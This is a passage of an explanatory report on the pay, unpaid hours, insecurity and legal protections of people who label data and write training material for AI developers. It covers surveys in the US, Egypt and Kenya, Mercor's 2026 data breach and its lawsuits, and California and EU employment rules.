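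Workers in lower-wage countries mostly label data, moderate content or do microtasks, which are tiny jobs with a fixed price each. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found people annotating images, transcribing speech, testing apps and liking posts for money. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) found that most of its respondents in Kenya labelled data and half moderated content. Little of this work produces reasoning data, but some of the companies that sell it sell reasoning data too. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that Scale AI's subsidiary Outlier lists work for biologists and programmers at $30 to $50 an hour, while another subsidiary, Remotasks, pays labellers by the task.

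Education doesn't separate these groups very well. About 60% of the Egyptian respondents had a bachelor of science or a technical degree. In the American report, a worker with a PhD says a vendor recruited biologists as experts, then gave them almost entirely the same work as everyone else.

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

The highest pay figures come from advertisements and headlines. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives the highest rate in its title, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

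AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* is a better guide to ordinary offers. The site collects listings from the platforms' public job boards every hour, and on 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Pay varies widely by platform. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller company. For law roles alone, platform medians ranged from $20 to $141 worldwide, partly because the platforms hire in different countries.

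Mercor's Brendan Foody said on a podcast in September 2025 that Mercor paid an average of $95 an hour, while Scale and Surge paid an average of about $30, Business Insider reported. The $30 figure is a competitor's claim, and it is hard to compare with the rates Surge advertised for professionals a year later.

| Who | Kind of figure | Pay | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | advertised rate | $400 an hour | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
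| Mathematicians and scientists, roles open to US residents | advertised median | $90 an hour | November–December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| All Mercor contractors | average stated by the company | $95 an hour | September 2025 | Business Insider |
| US data workers, many of them raters | median reported by workers | $15 an hour | April–July 2025 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Egyptian microtask workers | average reported by workers | $1.22 an hour | 2024 | Raymond and colleagues |
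| Kenyan data workers | commonest band reported by workers | $200–300 a month | December 2025 | Wilson and colleagues |

Workers can't predict their income from an hourly rate unless they also know how many hours are on offer. According to 茄子, Mercor's contractors received about $410 million in the first half of 2026. Divided among the roughly 30,000 people who work on its platform in a week, that is about $530 each per week, or five and a half hours of work at $95 an hour. These figures come from different dates, and the average rate may have fallen since 2025, but even at $40 an hour, the average week would be only 13 hours.

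Some people earn much more than that. A passage of Dzieza's article reprinted by Longreads describes a playwright who earns $10,000 a month from this work and a chemist who has also found jobs demonstrating poker and singing. Dzieza attributes such incomes to speed, luck and the right combination of skills. Most of the evidence from professionals who do this work consists of interviews like these, so it is unclear what a typical lawyer or physician earns.

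### Hours without pay

The rate for paid hours can also be well above what a worker earns for all the time the job takes. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* gives the example of John, a British worker whose starting rate of $15 an hour was a few cents above the minimum wage at the time. In three months, John did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Spread over all 48 hours, the rate was

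36 × $15 ÷ (36 + 12) = $11.25

which is below the legal minimum. John also spent two hours preparing for a project that never took place. At Scale AI, contractors complained in 2025 of long unpaid onboarding sessions, according to Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, which draws on interviews with five current and former contractors.

Professionals also do unpaid work. Mercor sets a target time for each task and records working hours with a program called Insightful, which can deduct minutes it classes as unproductive. Chris, a television writer whom Dzieza interviewed, turned the program off while reading instructions and kept working for free after the target time ran out. On another project, a retail expert's target for one task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Someone who still needed eight hours but recorded only three and a half would earn 44%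 of the advertised rate, or about $20 an hour on a $45 contract.

The retail expert's job was to write requests that a model would fail. Given less time, the expert turned the tracker off, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to defeat them, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Data companies say they need tracking software to count hours accurately and to catch this kind of cheating. But in this case the tracker was easy to avoid, and the shrinking time target seems to have encouraged the cheating.

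In the American report, a former worker describes Outlier projects with a one-hour limit, after which the task disappeared and the worker was paid nothing for the hour. On another project, workers had two hours to make a model misbehave and were paid nothing if they failed. Workers could therefore go unpaid because the model was too good, which becomes more likely as models improve.

### The survey of American data workers

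The Alphabet Workers Union-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 to find out how common such problems are, and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Union members tested the questionnaire before the organisers posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks.

The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which would come to $22,620 over a full year. Median hourly pay was $14.60 for part-time employees, $20.50 for independent contractors and $21 for full-time employees. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food or medical care.

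Unpaid time was widespread:

- **Waiting.** Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay when no tasks were available.
- **Tests.** 53% said they got no pay for the tests that decide who qualifies for a project.
- **Training.** 26% got no pay for training, and among independent contractors this rose to 56%.
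- **Suspensions.** 31% had lost access to work at some point, nearly always without pay. One worker on Outlier returned after three months because a manager stepped in, and suspected that an automatic flag had caused the suspension.

A person with the median pay and hours who also spends eight unpaid hours a week waiting earns an effective $11.76 an hour. Of the 22 respondents who had calculated their own effective pay, 16 (73%) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some time. This is a small group, and people who suspect a problem are probably the most likely to do this calculation.

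The same caution applies to the whole survey, because respondents chose to take part and many probably heard about it through organised workers. People with grievances had more reason to answer, but the confidentiality agreements may have kept some of the most worried workers away. The survey can't establish what share of American data workers get suspended or need public assistance. It also provides little information about lawyers and physicians, since the sample comes largely from companies that employ raters. It does show that suspensions without pay happen at large vendors, and interviewees explain how. Small differences between percentages aren't reliable, and the report itself gives the share of independent contractors as 19% in one place and 23% in another.

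Despite all this, many respondents wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home, taking breaks when they needed them and arranging their hours around children or illness. A contractor on Google projects had moved from an on-site job to online work after catching COVID three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A third of respondents reported a disability. The report gives answers from 42 of them about special arrangements at work, and only three had any. Flexibility helps people who can't easily take another job, but it also makes low pay harder for them to refuse.

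Some of the complaints are about conditions that can affect the quality of the data. About seven in ten respondents had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of these felt that the times were often too short for accurate work. Most also said that they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they didn't know enough to judge. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed this in late 2024 and now encourages them to rate the parts they understand. A rater who does this may approve a well-written medical answer that contains a mistake they can't spot.

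### Low and irregular earnings in Egypt

Raymond and colleagues posted their survey as a task on two microtask platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, between May and September 2024. The survey had 133 questions and received 639 complete responses. They also ran ten small focus groups, nearly all in 2025. Recruiting on the platforms avoids relying on a union's contacts, but it probably favours people who are active there and misses those who have given up. It also can't represent Egyptians who work for an outsourcing firm.

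Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, compared with a national average that the researchers put at $1.01. They spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, so they earned an average of $58.76 a month, well below Egypt's minimum wage of about $147. A 40-hour week at the same rate would bring in about $211 a month. The larger problem seems to be scarce or irregular work. Nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month, and for many, income varied dramatically over three months.

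Three-quarters of respondents nevertheless depended on the platforms to pay their bills, though nearly half had another job. Most said they did the work mainly because they needed the money, and a preference for working from home was another important reason. Collecting the money can be difficult. One worker said Clickworker held earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and they then didn't reach the worker's card until the start of the next month. About 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt.

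The researchers also report complaints about pay differences by nationality. One focus-group member claimed that a task worth $20 in Egypt would pay $450 elsewhere. This is one worker's impression, but the job boards show that some rates can be many times higher than others for apparently similar work.

### African outsourcing firms and their workers

Outsourcing firms are a different kind of employer, with managers, shifts and often an office. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 firms that do content moderation and data labelling. Ten of them had active operations in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries, and they mainly served clients in North America and Europe. The researchers used company websites and the knowledge of people who had worked in the industry. The map is useful for tracing which firms operate where, but its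 staff numbers are less reliable. It lists more than three million employees for one firm, Africashore, which is not believable.

Pidoux and colleagues' questionnaire reached 81 people through the African Content Moderators Union, whose committee members co-wrote the paper. All but three respondents had been content moderators, and 18 of these had also labelled data. Most had lost or left their jobs when they answered. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya, and well over half of those who named an employer had worked for Sama, an American outsourcing company. The sample therefore consists mainly of former moderators in Kenya, and the researchers call their study exploratory.

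Within that group, 38 of 62 people said they worked more than eight hours a day. Fifteen of 63 had contracts shorter than three months, and seven had no contract. The pay bands add up to 47 of 58 people earning $500 a month or less, while average monthly earnings in Kenya were $590. (The paper's total of 42 seems to omit the five lowest-paid people.) More than four in five feared reprisals if they spoke up. Those who had left could speak with less risk, but they may also have had worse experiences than those who stayed.

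The December 2025 survey by Wilson and colleagues is more directly relevant to AI training, since 120 of its 134 respondents labelled data. The respondents came from a messaging channel run by a Kenyan data workers' collective. About half worked between 40 and 60 hours a week. Sixty saw graphic content every day, and people who saw more of it did not earn more. Both Kenyan studies used the networks of organised workers and shared a co-author, Mophat Okinyi, who once worked for Sama, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples would be.

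### The Kenyan labellers of 2023

Kenya became known for AI data work in 2023, when Time magazine reported that Sama's employees there had earned less than $2 an hour classifying toxic text for OpenAI. This safety labelling helped train software to recognise such text and keep it out of ChatGPT's answers. The workers did not write reasoning traces or rubrics, so their case is part of the history of the AI workforce but provides little evidence about how experts produce reasoning data today.

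Developers' spending has since moved towards experts, most of whom work from home under very different terms. Data workers in Nairobi have organised, and their Data Labelers Association had about 800 members by October 2025. Whether their pay has risen is much less clear. Someone who earns $200 to $300 a month for 40 to 60 hours a week makes roughly $0.80 to $1.70 an hour, no better than the figure Time reported. The comparison is rough because Wilson and colleagues surveyed volunteers and recorded pay and hours in wide bands.

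Fifty-one of their respondents said they had worked directly for OpenAI, currently or previously. Some may have meant only that they worked on its projects. Several people in the other Kenyan study named both Facebook and the outsourcing firm that had hired them as employers.

Scale AI disputes that its subsidiaries underpay workers. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Nairobi association, compared pay on Remotasks with modern slavery, and Dawn reports that some tasks there pay about one cent and can take hours. Scale replied that it pays at least the local minimum wage everywhere it operates, warns workers about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental-health support and an anonymous hotline. Both accounts of pay can be true only if such tasks are rare or Scale counts working time differently from the workers. The company would not comment on the lawsuits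 workers have filed in the United States over pay and employment status.

### Projects that end without warning

In 2025 several companies cut generalist work. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Scale laid off about 200 employees and ended the contracts of 500 contractors in July, a month after Meta's investment. Scale's interim chief executive blamed changes in demand. In September, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed more than 500 data labellers to give priority to better-paid specialists. Scale cut a team of generalist contractors the following month.

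The best-documented case is a Mercor project for Meta, code-named Musen, on which people tagged the contents of Instagram videos. More than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, and several said they had expected it to run until the end of the year. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told them the project was ending because its scope had changed, and shortly afterwards offered them places on another called Nova. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) gives the old rate as $21 an hour and the new one as $16, a difference of $150 a week for somebody working 30 hours.

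Workers told Dzieza that Nova was exactly the same job. Mercor had also removed most of the project's chat channels, including those for help and support, and workers could no longer send each other direct messages. This made it harder for thousands of people to discuss a 24% pay cut. A Mercor spokesperson called Business Insider's information inaccurate but declined to give details, so it is unclear which part the company disputes. It is also unclear whether Meta had reduced what it paid.

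Google's contracted raters also faced job cuts in 2025. In interviews for the American report, one rater said people pushed themselves to meet unrealistic time limits because of layoffs. Another said the head of the rating projects told staff to speed up or lose their jobs, because their company had not yet secured the contract. GlobalLogic hires both directly and through at least seven staffing firms, and the report suggests that it makes these firms bid against each other. A worker with a PhD said that managers had promised raises to some of the first people laid off, and that good work did not protect people from losing their jobs.

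Accounts published in 2026 show the same insecurity in better-paid work. Katya, a former journalist and marketing writer who was saving for a deposit on a flat, joined a well-paid Mercor project writing rubrics. Work stopped after two days, and Mercor cancelled the project a few days later. A later project was nearly identical but paid $8 an hour less and also required finding requests that a model would fail. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said demands had risen while time limits and pay had fallen. Mimi, a screenwriter, heard for five weeks that a project was about to begin. When tasks appeared, often in the evening, Mimi had to start at once or risk getting none. Bianet found in October 2026 that even people earning $150 an hour or more were easy to replace.

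Foody has said that treating excellent people incredibly well is the most important thing in this market, and workers who joined Mercor early in its expansion reported better pay and human supervisors who answered questions. Former managers at data companies told Dzieza that vendors often start this way, then let conditions worsen as they compete for large contracts from about half a dozen buyers. When a vendor loses one of these contracts, its contractors bear most of the loss.

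Vendors can also find replacements easily. In August 2025, Handshake had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each one attracted 26% more applications. Training models had become the only source of income for Chris, the television writer. Futurism reports that Katie Williams, a video editor, had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months and joked with friends about training AI to take over the job.

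## What happens to workers' personal data, work samples and professional knowledge?

Experts hand over a lot of personal data before a vendor pays them anything, and in March 2026 hackers downloaded some of this data from Mercor. Experts also have little control over their finished work. They usually receive one payment for it, while the developer that buys it can train many models on it.

### What vendors collect

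A vendor that hires thousands of remote workers has to find out who they are, whether they know their subject and how long they work. Hausfeld, a law firm that is suing Mercor, gives the fullest list of what this can involve on its web page *Mercor Data Breach*. These are allegations, but much of the list fits Contrary Research's account of Mercor's hiring. The table adds samples of earlier work, which applicants commonly use to show their skill.

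| Data | Likely use | Further risk |
|---|---|---|
| Passport or other identity document | Confirming who the applicant is | Thieves can open accounts in the person's name |
| Facial biometric data (measurements that identify a face) | Matching the person on camera to the document | Nobody can change their face after a leak |
| Tax forms and bank details | Paying contractors and reporting the payments | Fraud |
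| Background checks | Screening applicants | An error can cost someone work without their knowledge |
| Recorded interviews | Judging knowledge and communication | Impersonation, or use as training data |
| Screenshots and activity logs | Counting hours and detecting cheating | They capture whatever else is on the screen |
| Samples of earlier work | Judging skill | An employer or client may own them |

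Vendors ask for some of this when people apply, so they also hold data on people who never get any work.

### The case for monitoring, and the complaints about it

Data companies defend tracking software as a way to count hours and catch cheating. They have a point, because a developer that pays for a physician's judgement doesn't want an answer from a chatbot, or from a student the physician has passed the job to. A screenshot might show the chatbot window, but workers can turn the tracker off, as Dzieza's retail expert did, or use a second computer. A vendor could probably record typing and pasting in its own task window, as the Mechanical Turk researchers did in 2023, without capturing the rest of the screen.

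Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, who are suing Mercor in Texas, allege that its tracking program, Insightful, took screenshots at random during work sessions. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a site for compliance professionals, they say the program captured personal emails, bank and medical information, companies' source code and lawyers' confidential messages. They also allege Mercor supplied this material to unnamed AI companies for training.

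In October 2025, before the breach, the plaintiffs in *Cox v. Mercor* accused Mercor and OpenAI of installing intrusive monitoring software on workers' own computers and of misclassifying the workers as independent contractors.

### How hackers reached Mercor's data

Mercor used LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. Someone took over a LiteLLM maintainer's account on PyPI, a public site for Python software, and published two malicious versions of the library on 24 March 2026. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM's developers think the attack began with Trivy, a tool in their release process.

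*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the malicious code to a hacking group called TeamPCP. The code collected passwords and access keys from systems that installed it. LiteLLM's developers removed it within hours, but this did not cancel the keys the hackers already had. Mercor says in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

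Mercor publicly confirmed the incident on 31 March. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes and published samples. They appeared to include messages from Mercor's internal chat and two videos of contractors talking to its AI systems. The company's own account is much narrower:

| | Mercor's account | Claims by hackers or plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | "Only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 people |
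| Personal data | Sensitive information, with no evidence of fraudulent use | 211 gigabytes of candidate records and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
| Company and client data | Very limited effect on customers' information | 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data |

The two figures for the number of people may be compatible, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. Mercor (2026) also says that the breach affected no employee data, but it treats its experts as contractors, so this statement does not cover them.

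Mercor emailed experts in early April and sent detailed letters in late June, three months after the breach. It offered them two years of free credit monitoring if they enrolled by 1 October. Credit monitoring can alert someone to a loan taken out in their name, but not recover a video of their face and voice.

### How clients reacted

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated the March data breach. It later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI said it was investigating, and Anthropic declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal.

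On 25 June, Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" over the past few months. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's decision, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) also treats Meta as a customer lost to the breach. Mercor's revenue still grew, and its valuation doubled to $20 billion in November, so losing one large client over security evidently didn't deter the others or investors.

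### The lawsuits

Contractors filed the first suits on 1 April, and HR Dive counted at least four in the federal court for Northern California that month. By late April there were at least seven proposed class actions across the country, according to Bindley (2026), in *USA*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal article. These four show the range of allegations:

| Suit | Court and date | Main allegations |
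|---|---|---|
| *Gill v. Mercor* | Northern California, 1 April | Mercor did not encrypt sensitive data, require a second proof of identity at login or watch for suspicious activity |
| *Esson v. Mercor* | Northern California, 1 April | Mercor failed to protect the tax forms that a contractor submitted with each new assignment for a year |
| *White and Beltran v. Mercor and others* | Northern Texas, amended 5 April | Security failures by several companies, and use of workers' screenshots to train AI |
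| *Ananthula v. Mercor* | Northern California, 21 April | Mercor built employment profiles that people could not properly see, correct or challenge |

The Texas suit also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, a company that helped LiteLLM obtain security certificates. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. Mercor was not Delve's customer, so the claim concerns how far Mercor could rely on LiteLLM's certificates.

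In PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, Mercor calls the claims "speculative" and says "we comply with all relevant laws and regulations". No court had found any defendant liable when ComplianceHub.Wiki reviewed the first five suits in April. Mercor still denied the allegations after finishing its own investigation in June.

The contractors may not get to argue their case before a jury. In June, Mercor asked a Texas judge to send a separate suit about misclassification to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is private and often requires people to bring their claims one by one. If Mercor made the same request in the breach suits and won, the public would probably learn much less about its data practices.

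Even a successful class action may cost Mercor little. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of American data-breach settlements from 2018 to 2021, which typically paid $1 to $5 per person. For 40,000 people, that is $40,000 to $200,000. Mercor says it pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. Leaked identity documents and biometric data could justify a larger settlement, but a settlement at the 2018 to 2021 rates would give the company little financial reason to collect less data.

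### Material that belongs to someone else

Experts are useful to developers partly because of where they have worked. A consultant, for example, knows how a firm prices its projects and may still have the spreadsheet used to do it. American law generally lets people take their skills from one job to the next, but an employer normally owns the documents that employees write for it. The employer may also have rights over a secret method, even if it exists only in an employee's memory.

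A banker with a few hours to build a realistic valuation model has an obvious reason to start from an old one. Removing the client's name protects the client's identity, but the employer may still own the formulas and text. A physician who adapts a real case also has to protect the patient's privacy.

Experts who submit an employer's confidential material take the most personal risk, because they signed the employer's confidentiality agreement and can lose their jobs for breaking it. A lawyer or doctor might also face professional discipline. The vendor and the developer can be liable too if they knew, or should have known, that a trade secret reached them improperly. A vendor can require experts to promise that they have the right to submit everything they send, but the secret's owner can still sue the vendor, and few freelancers could reimburse the vendor for a large damages award.

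Scale AI sued both Mercor and a former Scale executive in September 2025. Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) summarises the claim that the executive stole documents while Mercor was recruiting him, and that they amounted to "a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale". These were business documents, not training data, but a bank that found its valuation model in a training set could likewise sue both the banker and the vendor.

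Plaintiffs in the breach suits allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own, which Mercor disputes. White and Beltran also point to a contradiction. Mercor's contracts forbid experts to disclose their employers' secrets, but its software, they say, could take screenshots of those secrets. An expert who follows the contract could still expose an employer's documents by opening them during a work session.

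Mistakes of this kind are hard to undo. A developer can delete a file from its dataset, but removing what a model has already learned from that file is much harder.

### Ownership, secrecy and later work

Vendors like Mercor need experts to sign an intellectual property agreement because freelancers in the United States normally keep the copyright in what they write unless they sign it away. A physician who has signed away the copyright in a rubric for chest pain can't sell the same text to a second vendor, but can still write a differently worded rubric from the same medical knowledge, which copyright doesn't protect.

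Secrecy clauses go further, since they can cover a project's instructions, its tasks and the client's name. Developers have good reasons to want them. A competitor could learn a lot from a list of tasks that a model fails, and test questions lose their value once they leak. But these clauses can prevent experts from showing their best work to future employers or finding out which company's model they are training.

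A ban on working for competitors would be worse for people who piece together an income from several vendors. California, where Mercor has its headquarters, does not enforce most such bans. But a confidentiality clause can have some of the same effect, because someone who has learned one developer's grading rules can't easily forget them when writing rubrics for another.

### Paid once to train a competitor

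The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, describes Mercor's contractors as helping to make their own and their colleagues' jobs obsolete. That is a prediction, but the objection still applies if a model only takes over some of the work or lowers its price. The experts then lose income to a system they were paid once to improve, and so do colleagues who neither agreed to this nor were paid for it.

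The argument that experts knowingly agree to this work has some force for a well-paid surgeon who does it out of curiosity, but less for the television writer who had no other source of income, or for anyone who doesn't know which company will use their work. Experts also can't consent on behalf of their colleagues.

Another reply is that the price already includes compensation, since some rates are well above what the experts could earn elsewhere. But experts can only guess at their future losses, and competition between them keeps the price down. Suppose a developer offers 1,000 tax lawyers $20,000 each to write tasks. If all of them accept, the resulting model will cost each lawyer $50,000 in future earnings, and each lawyer's tasks will cause an equal share of that loss, or $50. A lawyer who accepts gains $20,000 and adds only $50 to their own loss, so it makes sense for each of them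 to accept, even though each ends up $30,000 worse off when all 1,000 do.

An individual lawyer in the same example can fairly argue that the work would be done anyway, because one refusal would change almost nothing. The developer can't use this defence, because it makes the offer to all of the lawyers. The lawyers could get better terms by bargaining together, but the developer might then recruit abroad or have models write more of the tasks.

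Lost income matters, but a good tax model would also help people who can't afford a lawyer. Professionals have always taught students who later compete with them. But a student takes years to train and can serve a limited number of clients, while a developer can run a model for millions of people at once.

Mercor argues that "as AI gets more powerful, human expertise gets more valuable". This may prove true for people who can check work that models do badly. But models already write much of the rubric material that experts used to write, so it probably won't be true of every expert or every task.

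### Royalties and shares

Royalties would link an expert's income to how much a developer uses their work. Union contracts already entitle screenwriters, some of whom now train models, to similar payments when studios reuse a film or programme. However, measuring what one rubric added to a model is harder than counting broadcasts.

In principle, the Shapley value, a concept from game theory, could measure each contributor's share exactly. It credits each contributor with the average improvement their data brings, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. With only 20 contributors there are 2²⁰ possible groups, so a developer would need to train and test about a million models. Estimates take fewer runs but would still be expensive for a large model. A flat payment each time a developer reuses a task would be easier to calculate, but experts would need access to training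 records that developers keep secret.

Giving experts shares in the vendor would avoid the measurement problem, because the shares could be divided by hours worked, which vendors already record. EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that each of Mercor's three founders owns 21% of the company. At the $20 billion valuation, 1% would be worth $200 million, or about $6,700 for each of 30,000 contractors. The shares could lose much of their value if a few large clients left, and they would not give experts any part of what developers earn from the models.

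Colleagues who never worked for a vendor would get nothing from either scheme. A profession-wide fund paid for by AI developers could compensate them, but someone would have to decide which professions had lost income because of AI, and how much.

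## Which laws protect data workers, and where do they fall short?

Labour law mostly protects employees, but vendors usually hire expert annotators as independent contractors. California law makes that classification hard to justify, and newer European and international rules give freelancers some rights. All these rights are hard to enforce, especially when the worker, the vendor and the AI developer are in three different countries.

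### Why so much depends on employment status

California employers must pay employees at least the minimum wage and extra for overtime, allow meal and rest breaks, and refund work expenses. Independent contractors have none of these protections, as Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* explains. Clarkson represents workers who are suing vendors, but this part of its account is uncontroversial. Contractors also have no right to paid sick leave. If compulsory training is unpaid, an employee can claim wages for those hours whatever the contract says, while a contractor can usually claim only what the contract promises.

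Employment status also determines who can organise. American federal law protects employees who form a union, but not independent contractors. Contractors who agree on a common price may break antitrust law, because they count as competing businesses. A group of tax lawyers who jointly refused to write tasks for less than $200 an hour would be taking that risk.

Reclassifying annotators as employees could raise vendors' costs and make it harder for them to adjust their workforce. Sacra's *Surge AI labor misclassification risk*, a note for investors, predicts that Surge would have to pay for overtime, breaks, training time and expenses, supervise schedules more closely, and expand projects more slowly. Some annotators might dislike the closer supervision, since many do this work because they can choose their hours. Employees can legally have flexible hours, but a company that owes overtime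 has a reason to limit that flexibility.

### California's three-part test

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves three conditions, listed in King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The table applies these conditions to a hospital physician who writes rubrics at home for ten hours a week, for a fixed hourly rate and with tracking software running.

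| What the vendor must prove | Facts that help the vendor | Facts that help the physician |
|---|---|---|
| The physician works free from its control | The physician chooses the hours and can turn down projects | The vendor sets the guidelines, target times and pay, and records the screen |
| The work is outside its usual business | It may describe itself as a marketplace that introduces experts to developers | It sells rubrics, or at least the labour that produces them |
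| The physician runs an independent business of the same kind | The physician may also write for other vendors | Treating patients is a different occupation from writing rubrics |

The vendor has to prove all three conditions. A company like Surge would struggle most with the second, because its main product is training data. The third is also difficult, because a hospital job doesn't make someone an independent rubric writer.

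The answer is less certain for some experts because California applies an older, more flexible test to certain occupations, including lawyers and accountants practising their profession. If a lawyer claims to be an employee, a vendor could argue that writing a legal memo for a model is legal practice, even though the memo has no client. It could also call someone who writes reasoning traces a freelance writer, another exempt occupation. But that exemption requires, among other things, that writers can set or negotiate their own rates, and many platforms simply post a rate. The exemption for physicians covers services to or by health care organisations, so it probably doesn't help a data vendor.

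### The suits against Scale AI and Surge AI

Steve McKinney, a former worker on Scale's Outlier platform, sued the company in San Francisco in December 2024. The complaint alleged that Scale had advertised $25 to $40 an hour but reduced or refused pay when a task ran past its time limit, according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). According to King & Siegel, a firm that represents employees, McKinney called Scale's control over workers "Orwellian" and alleged that the company took periodic screenshots and moved workers to lower-paid projects without notice. Two more suits followed within weeks. In one, workers said they had to write disturbing prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support.

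Scale disputed the claims, and the two sides settled the wage case through mediation before trial. The San Francisco court has given preliminary approval to a $12.5 million fund. The fund covers people who worked for Scale, its affiliate Smart Ecosystem or the staffing firm HireArt while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Scale denied liability, and a settlement creates no precedent, so the case leaves open whether Scale's workers were employees.

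King & Siegel treats the size of the settlement as evidence that Scale feared losing under the three-part test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid legal costs and publicity. The settlement fund covers more than five years and equals about 1.4% of Scale's 2024 revenue. If lawyers took a third and 10,000 people shared the rest, each would receive about $830. A company could treat a settlement of this size as an ordinary business expense and keep the same contracts.

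A worker brought a similar class action against Surge on 20 May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports the claim that Surge deliberately misclassified annotators to save on labour. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action*, annotators had to do unpaid training and had little say over their projects, pay or deadlines. Clarkson's accounts give only the worker's side and record no ruling.

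Being an employee doesn't guarantee pay for every hour either. Gazetteer SF, a local news site, describes another suit against Scale, by a woman who says she was a full-time employee. She alleges that the company's time-tracking software didn't count meetings and phone calls, that she received no meal or rest breaks, and that Scale discouraged her from recording overtime. Employees can bring such claims without first having to prove that they are employees rather than contractors.

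### The weaker federal test

Outside California, many American workers depend on the federal Fair Labor Standards Act, which does not presume that a worker is an employee. Courts weigh several factors together to decide whether workers depend economically on the company or are in business for themselves. A 2024 rule listed six of these factors. In May 2025, the Department of Labor told its investigators to stop applying that rule while the department reconsidered it, though private plaintiffs could still rely on it. In February 2026, the department proposed a replacement that gives most weight to control over the work and the opportunity for profit or loss.

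These two factors could conflict for an expert annotator. The freedom to accept or refuse projects suggests a contractor, but an hourly rate suggests an employee because it leaves little room to earn more through business skill. The department had also investigated Scale under federal law but dropped the case, according to Gazetteer SF. Workers therefore depend heavily on private lawsuits to enforce their federal rights.

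### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's approach is closer to California's. Its Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires courts and authorities to presume an employment relationship when the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides which facts show control, so the same annotator could count as an employee in one member state and a freelancer in another.

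Most of the directive's rules on automated management also protect genuine freelancers. A platform has to tell people which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. It may not process data about their emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while they aren't working. A human has to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the person affected can demand an explanation and a review. These rights would have been useful to the American on Outlier who was locked out for three months and suspected that an automatic flag was the cause.

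The directive probably covers expert annotators who work in the EU for foreign vendors. It applies wherever the platform is based, but only to companies that organise the work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Mercor's AI interviews and time tracking seem to count as such systems. A chemist in Lyon who writes rubrics for Mercor could therefore rely on the directive. It would not protect a chemist doing the same work in Nairobi, even for a French vendor.

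Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and AlgeriaTech, a news site, describes implementation as varying from country to country. Delay matters to workers because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't create a presumption that contradicts national law.

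### The 2026 convention on platform work

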